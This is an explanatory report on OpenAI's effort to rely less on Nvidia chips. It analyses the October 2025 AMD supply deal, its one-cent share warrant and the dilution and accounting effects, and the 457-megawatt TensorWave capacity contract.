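# OpenAI's AMD partnership and its effort to depend less on Nvidia

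## What Fortune reported and what dependence on Nvidia means

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs its AI models almost entirely on chips from one supplier, Nvidia, and has been trying to change that. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AI chips from AMD, a rival chip designer, over several years. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI pushes forward with AMD partnership amid ongoing efforts to diversify*, a Fortune article of 17 November, reported that OpenAI had now named the first neocloud to supply capacity under that deal, a company called TensorWave. (A neocloud is a cloud company built around renting out AI chips.)

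A source familiar with OpenAI's computing infrastructure told Forlini that the company's models run almost entirely on Nvidia's GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, already spreads its work across chips from four suppliers.

One unnamed source is weak support for such a large claim, and "almost entirely" does not give a percentage, but other evidence agrees with it. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing power the leading AI companies use, treats OpenAI as a company that "predominantly uses Nvidia chips". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 as Nvidia hardware, assuming that chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom had not reached significant scale by then. According to Sowa's *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, a Polish article that draws on CNBC,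 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in autumn 2025 that everything OpenAI does runs on Nvidia. Neither the modeling assumption nor the seller's remark is a measurement, but together they make it unlikely that OpenAI had a large fleet of other chips in 2025.

The Fortune article came out during an unusual fortnight for Nvidia. Huang, who co-founded the company and had led it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the shares fell more than 14% that morning, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Dina (2026), *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reported the TensorWave contract on 16 November. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO,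 president* (2026). Huang's resignation does not explain the AMD deal, which OpenAI had signed a year earlier, and it probably does not explain the TensorWave contract, since four days is usually too short to negotiate six years of supply.

### Chips, racks and gigawatts

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at the same time. Video games created the market for GPUs, because drawing a frame means doing much the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. Neural networks, the mathematical systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, also need a lot of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so GPUs work well for them too. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Google and Amazon have designed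 their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. The term "AI accelerator" covers these chips as well as GPUs.

An AI company uses accelerators for training and inference. In training, it sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, by repeatedly adjusting them to fit data. In inference, it runs the finished model to produce answers. A big training run needs thousands of chips working in step, so a company will normally keep it on one kind of hardware. It is easier to bring in a second supplier for inference, because the work consists of millions of separate requests and a company can send some of them to different chips.

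Even for inference, the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Suppliers therefore sell rack-scale systems, cabinets in which fast links join dozens of GPUs so that they work as one machine. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72. In such a system, a GPU's raw arithmetic speed is a weaker guide to performance than it once was. Epoch AI has built an index for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. It models requests in which the system already holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has about 1,000 new ones to process. Such requests depend heavily on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that on this index one GB300 GPU does the work of eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, although its lead in raw arithmetic is much smaller. The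 index measures potential performance, though, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

Companies usually state the size of their chip fleets in gigawatts, a unit of electric power equal to 1,000 megawatts. This is useful for planning electricity supply, but a figure may cover the computing equipment alone or the whole building with its cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The amount of computing per gigawatt also varies by chip. Epoch AI usually measures computing in H100-equivalents, each representing as much peak 8-bit arithmetic as one H100 can do. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power and speed, a gigawatt of Nvidia's later GB200 chips provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents,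 compared with about 0.7 million for a gigawatt of H100s.

OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. The AMD contract covers about three times the 2025 figure, if both count power in the same way.

Chips also need software. Programmers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Nvidia makes CUDA, a platform for writing and running kernels on its own GPUs. AMD's counterpart is ROCm. Much existing AI code uses CUDA directly or through libraries, so a company that moves work to AMD has to translate, replace or retune some of its code.

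### How Nvidia came to dominate

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when few people wanted GPUs for anything except graphics. Researchers who later trained neural networks on GPUs wrote their code for CUDA, and others built on that code. As this software accumulated, new buyers had more reason to choose Nvidia. ChatGPT then turned a research market into an enormous commercial one. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

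Nvidia is still growing very fast. Its revenue slightly more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and its data-center business brought in about 93% of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The quarter ended before Huang resigned, so these figures don't reflect any harm his resignation may have done.

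Nvidia's market share is harder to pin down because it depends on what one counts. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. In Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026, which cover all AI chips sold to date, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the GB200 and GB300, makes up about half of the world's peak arithmetic and about 73% of its capacity to run agents. Those shares exclude Nvidia's older chips. Because OpenAI's main business is serving models to users, it will find Nvidia harder to replace than the peak arithmetic figure suggests.

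By these numbers, Google is Nvidia's strongest challenger. It shipped 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, against Nvidia's 2.96 million, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. AMD shipped 226,000 in the last quarter of 2025, about 5% of the total and roughly an eighth of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of the year. To fill its contract with OpenAI, AMD has to become a much larger supplier of AI chips than it was when it signed.

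### Four kinds of dependence

OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses. Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, own them and rent them to OpenAI, reportedly mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI therefore depends on Nvidia through what these companies buy. The Nvidia chips already installed will stay for years whatever deals OpenAI signs next, so Nvidia's share of OpenAI's computing capacity can fall only as fast as non-Nvidia capacity is added.

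OpenAI depends on Nvidia in several ways. It relies on Nvidia for chips, it pays prices that Nvidia has the power to set, its code is written to work with Nvidia's software, and it has sought money from Nvidia. A contract can reduce one of these dependencies without changing the others.

Supply is the plainest risk of depending on Nvidia. In early 2025 many cloud companies received Nvidia's GB200 racks but reportedly could not use them for months because the racks had heating problems. A customer with only one supplier has no alternative when a new generation has problems like these, or when chips are scarce. In its November 2025 results announcement, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

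AMD can help with both problems, within limits. Like Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, which only a few manufacturers make. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements. A customer that turns to AMD avoids the wait for Nvidia's chips but may still have to wait for AMD to get enough memory.

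AMD's chips may also not replace any of Nvidia's. Castanet's *OpenAI and chipmaker AMD sign chip supply partnership for AI infrastructure* reported that, when the deal was announced, Barclays analysts told investors it was less about taking share from Nvidia than a sign of how much computing AI needs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. At that rate of growth, OpenAI could take every AMD chip in the contract and still rent more Nvidia chips each year than the year before. Nvidia's share of OpenAI's hardware would fall, but a halt in Nvidia's deliveries would still do about as much damage.

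Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, meaning it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. A margin that wide leaves room to bargain on price if a customer can plausibly buy elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, calculates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying a single Google TPU, simply because it might buy them. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, not OpenAI's accounts, so the exact saving is uncertain, but the mechanism is believable. If it also holds for AMD, OpenAI could have benefited from the 2025 contract long before any AMD rack was running, and counting its chips would not reveal that benefit.

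Long-running AI agents show how a company can depend on Nvidia's software. When an agent has been working on a large program for an hour, the model keeps intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process everything again at each step. When many GPUs share the load, other software has to move those results quickly between machines and send each conversation to a machine that already holds the right ones. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's NIXL and AMD's MORI-IO among the tools for moving them. A company that has tuned its service around Nvidia's tool will probably have to repeat some of that tuning on AMD's racks, and it can't tell how good the racks are until it has done so.

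Habit adds to OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in published AI research and projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of them in 2026. These mentions give some indication of the hardware that newly hired engineers already know, though they are a poor guide to what OpenAI runs in private.

Nvidia is an investor in OpenAI as well as a supplier. In September 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, alongside a plan for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The supplier thus helps to finance its own sales, and a customer that needs the cash has a reason to keep buying. OpenAI is one of many companies in which Nvidia has invested. Nvidia's investments in other firms stood at $109.7 billion in late October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue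 Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). But the money may not come. Sowa reports that Nvidia acknowledged it could not be sure its plan with OpenAI would become a binding agreement. If it did not, a company that had budgeted for the investment would have to find the cash elsewhere, even if every GPU arrived on time.

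## The October 2025 contract and the share warrant

AMD offered OpenAI a stake in AMD, whereas Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI. On 5 October 2025, AMD and OpenAI signed a purchase agreement for Instinct GPUs, AMD's chips for AI data centers. The same day, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy a company's new shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each, until a set date. OpenAI earns the shares by buying chips or getting its cloud suppliers to buy them.

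AMD (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced the deal the next day in the same words. The 6 gigawatts would span several generations of chips, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the partnership to bring in "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

### One firm gigawatt out of six

OpenAI promised to buy only one of the 6 gigawatts of chips in the announcement. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after signing a major contract, records a "binding commitment" for the first gigawatt of MI450 Series GPUs, AMD's 2026 generation. The other five gigawatts appear only as a condition that OpenAI must meet to earn all of its shares. AMD has since used more careful wording, writing in its quarterly report for the period to 27 June 2026 that OpenAI "intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts"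 (AMD, 2026).

OpenAI had good reason not to commit to more. When the companies signed, the MI450 was still months from shipping and later generations were further away, so a firm order for all 6 gigawatts would have bound OpenAI to buy chips that nobody could yet test. But the firm part of the contract, one gigawatt, is only about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI stopped there, AMD would be a useful second supplier but nowhere near a replacement for Nvidia.

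Outsiders can't tell exactly what even the first gigawatt involves. AMD attached the warrant to its filing but left out the purchase agreement, so the price of the chips, the delivery schedule and the penalty for failing to buy them remain private. The published terms also don't specify whether a gigawatt refers to the power used by the chips alone or by the whole data center, which could change the amount of hardware by a factor of about two.

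### Authorized Purchasers

The contract counts purchases by OpenAI, its affiliates and "Authorized Purchasers", third parties through which OpenAI buys indirectly. Counting only OpenAI's own purchases would have been of little use to either side, because cloud companies own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI uses. If a cloud company is an Authorized Purchaser, the AMD racks it buys to rent to OpenAI count toward both the binding gigawatt and OpenAI's shares. The unpublished purchase agreement presumably covers how a company gets that status.

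OpenAI therefore receives the reward for chips that a cloud company pays for. The cloud company has to finance the racks, often by borrowing, and will want a rent that covers what it paid. OpenAI pays that rent and gets its discount later from AMD, in shares. Comparing only the rents OpenAI pays for AMD and Nvidia racks would leave out the warrant, and could make AMD's offer look like much less of a bargain than it is.

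The arrangement also makes it easier for OpenAI to keep its side of the deal, because it doesn't need the cash to buy a gigawatt of chips itself. It does need cloud companies that can raise the money, find the electricity and run AMD's hardware. If no cloud company wanted to buy AMD's racks, OpenAI would still have to buy them or break the contract.

### How OpenAI earns the shares

The warrant covers 160 million shares, divided into portions called tranches. Each tranche must meet one set of conditions for its shares to become "vested" and a second set for them to become "exercisable". OpenAI can buy only exercisable shares.

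Vesting depends partly on purchases. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 Series GPUs, and OpenAI gets the full 160 million shares only if it, its affiliates and the Authorized Purchasers buy 6 gigawatts. Later purchases can be other Instinct GPUs, including new generations.

Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the final tranche. AMD lists "stock performance thresholds" as a separate condition but has not published the details. These might require the shares to beat a market index or stay at a certain level for some time.

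Even after shares vest, OpenAI can exercise the warrant for them only if further conditions are met. AMD's filing describes these only as "certain other technical and commercial conditions", and the announcement mentions milestones that OpenAI must reach to make AMD deployments possible at scale. These conditions could greatly affect OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia. The first tranche vests on delivery, so it could vest even if the racks then sat unused in a warehouse. If the technical conditions require OpenAI to run real work on the racks, the company has a financial reason to make its software run well on AMD's chips, which a purchase order alone would not give it.

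Suppose OpenAI's suppliers have received the whole first gigawatt but AMD's share price is below the first target. As far as the published terms show, no shares vest. If the price later passes the target and AMD also meets the performance threshold, the first tranche vests, but OpenAI can't buy those shares until it has met the tranche's technical and commercial conditions.

AMD redacted the two schedules that govern this process, Exhibit E on vesting and Exhibit F on exercise, so the number of tranches, their sizes and the price targets below $600 are not public.

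The warrant expires at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 5 October 2030. AMD then automatically cancels all shares that are not yet exercisable, whether or not they have vested. Exercisable shares that OpenAI has not yet claimed convert automatically. The same happens earlier if AMD ends the purchase agreement for cause, for example after a serious breach by OpenAI, so OpenAI would keep the shares it had fully earned even if it broke the contract.

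The deadline is demanding. From the planned start of deployment in the second half of 2026, OpenAI has a little over four years to reach 6 gigawatts. It would have to add about 1.4 gigawatts a year, nearly three-quarters of its fleet at the end of 2025, from a supplier whose chips it had barely used at scale.

Once OpenAI owns shares, it can sell them. AMD agreed to register them for public sale at OpenAI's request, including through as many as three offerings run by investment banks. But OpenAI must not knowingly sell to anyone on a list of restricted buyers, which AMD also blacked out, and must give notice before privately transferring 10 million shares or more. Until it exercises the warrant, OpenAI has no vote and receives no dividends.

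The warrant itself is much harder to transfer. OpenAI generally needs AMD's consent to transfer it outside its own corporate group. The contract makes an exception related to the Investment Company Act, a US law that regulates companies whose main business is holding securities. If OpenAI's lawyers thought the AMD stake might bring OpenAI under that law, OpenAI could transfer the warrant to institutional investors without AMD's consent. The clause's drafters evidently thought the stake might become large enough to raise the question.

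### What the shares are worth

OpenAI can pay the exercise price in cash, which would come to $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, or it can give up a few shares instead. In that second case, called a cashless exercise, the number of shares it receives is

X = Y(A − B) / A

where Y is the number of shares for which OpenAI exercises the warrant, A is the market value of one AMD share and B is the exercise price. For A, the contract takes the average price over the five trading days before the exercise, weighting each day's trades by volume. Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026), a Swedish news report on AMD's third-quarter results, uses a share price of about $540. If OpenAI had earned all its shares and exercised the warrant at that price, it would receive

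X = 160,000,000 × (540 − 0.01) / 540 ≈ 159,997,037 shares.

It would give up about 2,963 shares and keep the rest, worth about $86.4 billion.

The formula is more useful for an ordinary warrant, which has an exercise price near the market price. With an exercise price of $500, OpenAI would receive only about 11.9 million shares, and none if AMD's share price fell below $500. With an exercise price of one cent, OpenAI receives almost the whole value of each share whatever AMD's share price is, so the warrant works more like a conditional gift of shares than a bet on their price.

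In the contract, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as "a sales discount or allowance" on the chips for income tax purposes. The warrant's opening paragraph describes it as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase agreement. The press release described its purpose more generally, as aligning the companies' strategic interests.

The size of the discount depends on how many shares OpenAI earns per gigawatt, which is secret. If, for illustration, it earned them in six equal parts, one for each gigawatt, each part would be about 26.7 million shares, worth $14.4 billion at $540 a share.

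AMD has not published a price per gigawatt either. According to VectorShift's summary of AMD's November 2025 earnings call, AMD put the potential revenue from the deal at well over $100 billion over the next few years. If that covers all 6 gigawatts, it comes to at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt. The table compares the value of the shares with this minimum.

| AMD share price | All 160 million shares | One-sixth of the shares | One-sixth as a share of $16.7 billion |
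|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32.0 billion | $5.3 billion | 32% |
| $400 | $64.0 billion | $10.7 billion | 64% |
| $540 | $86.4 billion | $14.4 billion | 86% |
| $600 | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion | 96% |

At the price in Realtid's report, OpenAI would get back shares worth 86% of what AMD received for the chips, and at $600 it would get back nearly all of it. There are good reasons to think that these figures overstate the discount. "Well over $100 billion" might mean $130 billion or more, which would lower the 86% to 66% or less. The tranches may not be equal, and OpenAI may sell its early shares well before AMD's stock nears the last price target. On the other hand, Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, values AMD's later deal with Meta, also for up to 6 gigawatts, at up to $60 billion. If OpenAI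 also paid $10 billion per gigawatt, its shares would be worth more than the chips at any share price above $375.

AMD almost certainly never intended to give an 86% discount. In the first half of 2026 it bought back 1.1 million shares for $221 million, or about $200 each. At that price, a sixth of the warrant is worth about a third of the minimum revenue per gigawatt, a generous but believable rebate for a company trying to win its first really large customer for AI racks. The rest of the discount comes from the rise in AMD's share price after the deal.

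This matters for OpenAI's bargaining position with Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it could not match an 86% discount in cash without selling its chips for less than they cost to make. AMD could not afford such a discount in cash either, since its gross margin was 54% in the quarter to June 2026. It can offer one only because it pays in shares and investors value them so highly. But the discount applies only to AMD's chips, and Nvidia may not cut its own prices in response, since it has little need to while it can sell every chip it makes.

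### Since the signing

No shares had vested by 27 June 2026. The first tranche requires delivery of one gigawatt, and MI450 sales were only just starting the following quarter. A rise in AMD's share price alone can't release any shares, because every tranche also depends on purchases. In November, Hu told analysts that the warrants would begin to dilute other shareholders once OpenAI and Meta had met the vesting and exercise conditions, and that AMD expected to give more guidance on the timing in 2027, according to Business Standard.

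The price of about $540 in Realtid's report is only 10% below the final target of $600, so AMD's shares could reach the target long before OpenAI has bought 6 gigawatts. The vesting schedule is blacked out, so it is unclear whether an early rise would still count if the price then fell. It might if the contract only requires AMD to reach $600 once. It might not if the price has to be above $600 when OpenAI completes its purchases, or has to stay there for several months.

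The warrants have already reduced AMD's reported profit, even though OpenAI has no shares yet. AMD recorded a charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, for OpenAI's and Meta's warrants in the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026, according to Aktiencheck's *AMD: Umsatz im dritten Quartal steigt um 45 Prozent* (2026), a German summary of the company's results. Business Standard gives $1.07 billion, also at 66 cents a share. The higher figure fits better because AMD had 1,659 million shares in the previous quarter, counting those it is likely to issue to employees. Dividing $1,097 million by that number gives 66 cents, while dividing $1.07 billion gives less than 65.

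The charge arises because AMD classifies the warrants as liabilities and revalues them every quarter, recording any increase as a loss. Their value depends mostly on AMD's share price, according to Realtid, so a rise in the share price reduces AMD's reported profit. Hu attributed the third-quarter charge to the higher share price and to changes in the estimated probability that the customers will meet their conditions, as Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI* (2026) reported. (Ámbito puts the charge at $1.2 billion, which does not match AMD's figure.) Hu also expects the charge to grow as the customers make progress, though a large enough fall in AMD's share price would offset that growth.

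The charge involves no cash and is recorded below operating profit, so it doesn't reduce revenue or operating profit. AMD's operating profit for the quarter was $2.83 billion, but its profit before tax was $1.87 billion. The warrant charge was larger than that difference, but investment gains and other items partly offset it. AMD also excludes the charge from its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 a share, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules. An investor who looked only at sales growth and adjusted earnings would therefore miss the value of the warrant AMD is giving OpenAI to get the sales.

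Part of the warrant's cost may later reduce AMD's reported revenue. Under US accounting rules, a supplier that gives shares to a customer normally deducts their grant-date value from the revenue on the sale. If AMD applies that rule here, it will deduct the warrant's October 2025 value from its OpenAI revenue, and the extra discount created by the later rise in its share price will not reduce its sales figures.

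Most of the potential cost of the two deals is still to come. At $540 a share, the 320 million shares that AMD has offered to OpenAI and Meta are worth about $173 billion. The third-quarter charge of $1.1 billion was less than 1% of that, which makes sense while the customers still have nearly all of their buying to do.

### Dilution

When AMD issues new shares for a cent each, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company, and the sale brings in almost nothing. AMD had 1,632 million shares at the end of June 2026. OpenAI's 160 million would be 9.8% of that, which is why its stake is commonly described as 10%. After AMD issued them, there would be 1,792 million shares, and OpenAI would own 8.9%. If Meta also earned all of its shares, the two customers would together own about 16%, and an investor who now owns 1% of AMD would own about 0.84%.

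OpenAI's warrant covers more shares than AMD's entire employee share plan, which allows 153 million in total after shareholders enlarged it in May 2026. AMD's remaining buyback authority would offset only about a tenth of the warrant. At the end of June the company could spend another $9.2 billion on buybacks, which would buy about 17 million shares at $540 each.

<br>

When the deal was announced, Hu nevertheless predicted that it would be "highly accretive" to adjusted earnings per share, meaning that it would raise them despite the extra shares. The prediction is plausible. AMD's adjusted profit of $3.47 billion in the third quarter would come to about $13.9 billion over a year at the same rate. To make up for 9.8% more shares, AMD would need about $1.4 billion more profit a year. At AMD's usual gross margin, one gigawatt of sales at $16.7 billion would bring in about $9 billion before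 operating costs and tax. Margins on AI racks may well be lower, but even much lower margins would leave enough profit to make up for the extra shares.

The warrant can be expensive for AMD's shareholders even if earnings per share rise every year. By the earlier calculation, AMD gave up $14.4 billion of shares for each gigawatt, more than the $9 billion of gross profit a gigawatt would bring in. But at $540, AMD's shares cost about 65 times its adjusted annual earnings, so issuing a tenth more shares takes only a modest amount of this year's profit from other shareholders. The shares are worth so much because investors expect profits to grow for a long time. If they are right, shareholders will have given OpenAI a part of much larger future profits.

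The price targets give shareholders some protection. OpenAI can't earn the final tranche unless AMD's shares reach $600, three times the average price AMD paid to buy back its own shares in the first half of 2026. At $600, AMD's existing shares would be worth about $980 billion, up from about $330 billion at $200. Most shareholders would happily give up $96 billion of shares for that. But AMD's shares could also rise because of its server processors, or because investors are excited about AI in general, and OpenAI would still benefit, provided that it buys the chips.

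### Is AMD paying for its own sales?

The main objection to the deal is that AMD is using its own shares to buy revenue. A cloud company buys racks from AMD, which reports the sale, and the purchase helps OpenAI earn AMD shares. OpenAI can sell those shares and use the money to pay rent to the cloud company, which uses the rent to pay off the racks. The investors who buy the shares thus help pay for the chips, and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. AMD also shows fast sales growth, which supports the share price that makes the arrangement valuable to OpenAI.

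Like AMD, other chip and cloud companies are increasingly using shares to win long-term orders from a few large customers, Business Standard reports, so the same companies are often each other's customers, suppliers and investors. Cerebras, a chip startup, gave OpenAI warrants against a $20 billion commitment. Marvell gave Google the right to buy a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants as part of a $60 billion chip deal. The worry is that these sales reflect less independent demand than they appear to, and that one company's trouble would spread quickly to the others.

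AMD also supports its customers without using warrants. By the end of June 2026, it had guaranteed data-center leases for some of its commercial partners, with terms of up to 15 years, and could lose as much as $4.1 billion if the partners defaulted. It had also agreed to rent computing capacity from cloud companies for several years, and expects to use this capacity itself or pass it on. The cloud companies can instead sell the capacity to others, which would reduce what AMD owes. When a chipmaker rents capacity from companies that buy its chips, those companies might be buying more chips than they otherwise would. AMD doesn't name the partners, so it is not clear how much of this support, if any, relates to OpenAI.

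The warrant is safer for AMD than some of these arrangements, because OpenAI gets no shares until the chips have been bought. If Nvidia invested cash in OpenAI and OpenAI then failed, Nvidia could lose its investment. If OpenAI stopped buying from AMD after half a gigawatt, AMD would keep the money from the chips it had sold and would owe no shares. These terms address the criticism that AMD is lending to a weak customer, but not the criticism that the discount is hard to see. A cash rebate of the same size would have visibly reduced AMD's revenue, and investors could have judged whether the sales were worth having.

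There is also demand for a second supplier. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, told Reuters that incentives had played a part in some of AMD's sales, but that the bigger issue was "pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia" and that AMD had started to compete on price and performance. AMD's results offer some support for this, since its data-center revenue more than doubled in the quarter to June 2026, before either customer had earned any shares. But AMD credited that growth to its EPYC server processors as well as its GPUs, and AMD's guarantees may have backed some of the cloud companies buying the GPUs. The figures are therefore a better sign of AMD's general health than of what customers would pay for its AI chips without such help.

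If demand was so strong, AMD probably had to offer OpenAI a tenth of the company partly because of timing. In October 2025 no customer had run AMD's new racks at scale, and OpenAI was agreeing to take on that risk and help with the software. A famous first customer also makes it easier to sell to others. These benefits would be worth a lot to AMD even if OpenAI had no doubts about the chips. The test of demand will be whether OpenAI buys the second gigawatt and those after it, when it will know how well the hardware works and have no obligation to buy more.

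By then much will depend on AMD's share price, which is the weakest part of the design. While the shares are high, OpenAI has a strong reason to order more AMD chips. If they fell back to $200, a sixth of the warrant would be worth $5.3 billion rather than $14.4 billion, and OpenAI might earn none of it, because the price would be below the remaining targets. A general fall in AI shares could easily cause this, and would probably also make it harder for OpenAI to raise money. OpenAI would then lose much of its discount on AMD's chips just when it most needed to save money, and AMD would have to persuade it to keep buying on the chips' merits alone.

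## The TensorWave contract and the first AMD racks at OpenAI

TensorWave, a young company in Las Vegas, is the first neocloud named under the AMD deal. On 16 November 2026, it announced a contract to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. The capacity will come from MI455X GPUs, part of AMD's MI450 Series, installed in Helios racks that each join 72 GPUs into one large machine. Dina reports that TensorWave is designing several US data centers around the racks, with OpenAI as the only tenant. The first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. Neither company has disclosed the price or the locations.

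Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) points out that neither company has clearly confirmed that the 457 megawatts count toward the 6 gigawatts in AMD's contract. They probably do. TensorWave's president, Piotr Tomasik, puts the contract at about 8% of the AMD program, and Uday Ruddarraju, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said it would "advance our previously announced partnership with AMD". OpenAI renting this much AMD hardware without ensuring that the purchases helped it earn AMD's shares would be odd.

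### How much computing is 457 megawatts?

The contract's 457 megawatts are 7.6% of the 6 gigawatts, or 45.7% of the first gigawatt. These percentages could be too low. The Chinese news report *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (每经网, 2026) describes the 457 megawatts as IT capacity, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. If AMD's contract counts the power of whole data centers, and cooling and losses add a quarter (an assumption for illustration), TensorWave's sites would contribute 571 megawatts, or 57% of the first gigawatt.

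This is a very large construction project. TensorWave has to build more than half the capacity of OpenAI's flagship data center in Abilene, Texas, which has 824 megawatts of IT power, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее* (2026), a Russian-language article on the biggest AI sites. But OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, to about 5.7 gigawatts, TensorWave's capacity would be only about 7% of the total when complete, even if OpenAI added nothing else in the meantime.

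TensorWave hasn't said how many GPUs it will install. The number depends on how much power each Helios rack draws, and Nvidia's hardware gives a rough starting point. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs some of the world's largest AI data centers, says half a gigawatt can power about 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, including their processors, networking and cooling. That is 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, or 164 kilowatts for 72 of them. The MI455X is newer and has more memory, so it may well need more power, and the table also shows two higher assumptions.

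| Assumed power per Helios rack | Racks in 457 megawatts | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 164 kilowatts (from Musk's GB300 figure) | 2,800 | 201,000 |
| 200 kilowatts | 2,300 | 165,000 |
| 250 kilowatts | 1,800 | 132,000 |

Musk's figure includes cooling and TensorWave's doesn't, so the first row is a little too low for GB300-class hardware. Still, 130,000 to 200,000 GPUs seems a reasonable guess.

### Who buys, who borrows and who pays

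OpenAI pays only for capacity, so TensorWave has to buy the GPUs, lease or build the sites, sign the power contracts and hire staff to run the machines. Most of this spending comes before OpenAI can use any racks, and a long contract with a famous customer helps persuade lenders that TensorWave will be able to repay them.

OpenAI depends on TensorWave to raise money and finish construction on schedule. It also takes on six years of payments for one generation of chips. Capacity that opens in early 2027 would stay under contract until 2033, and much better chips will almost certainly be on sale by then. Because TensorWave runs only AMD hardware, OpenAI probably can't ask it to install Nvidia GPUs instead if the AMD racks disappoint.

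The contract is unlikely to be worth less than $10 billion. The estimates of AMD's revenue in the previous section ran from $10 billion to $16.7 billion per gigawatt, which would put the AMD hardware for 457 megawatts at $4.6 billion to $7.6 billion. TensorWave also has to pay for buildings. It signed a lease for a site in Texas in August 2026 at about $2 million a year per megawatt, and at that rate 457 megawatts would cost $5.4 billion over six years. The total is $10 billion to $13 billion before interest, staff and profit. The real price could differ a lot, since OpenAI's sites may cost more or less than the Texas one.

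TensorWave has raised very little compared with that. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to Converge Digest's *TensorWave Raises $100M for Liquid-Cooled AMD GPU Cloud* (2025), and another $350 million in June 2026, in a round that valued it at $1.55 billion. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) projects a capital cost of $20.0 billion for a 528-megawatt site in Texas that the neocloud CoreWeave is filling with Nvidia chips. The site shares a name with AMD's Helios racks but is unrelated to them. At the same cost per megawatt, TensorWave's capacity for OpenAI would cost $17.3 billion, about 38 times the total of those two rounds.

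Lenders can supply much of the difference, landlords can pay for the buildings, and customers can pay early. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’*. It is not public whether OpenAI has agreed to pay TensorWave in advance. If it has, OpenAI is taking on some of the construction risk that a neocloud would otherwise bear.

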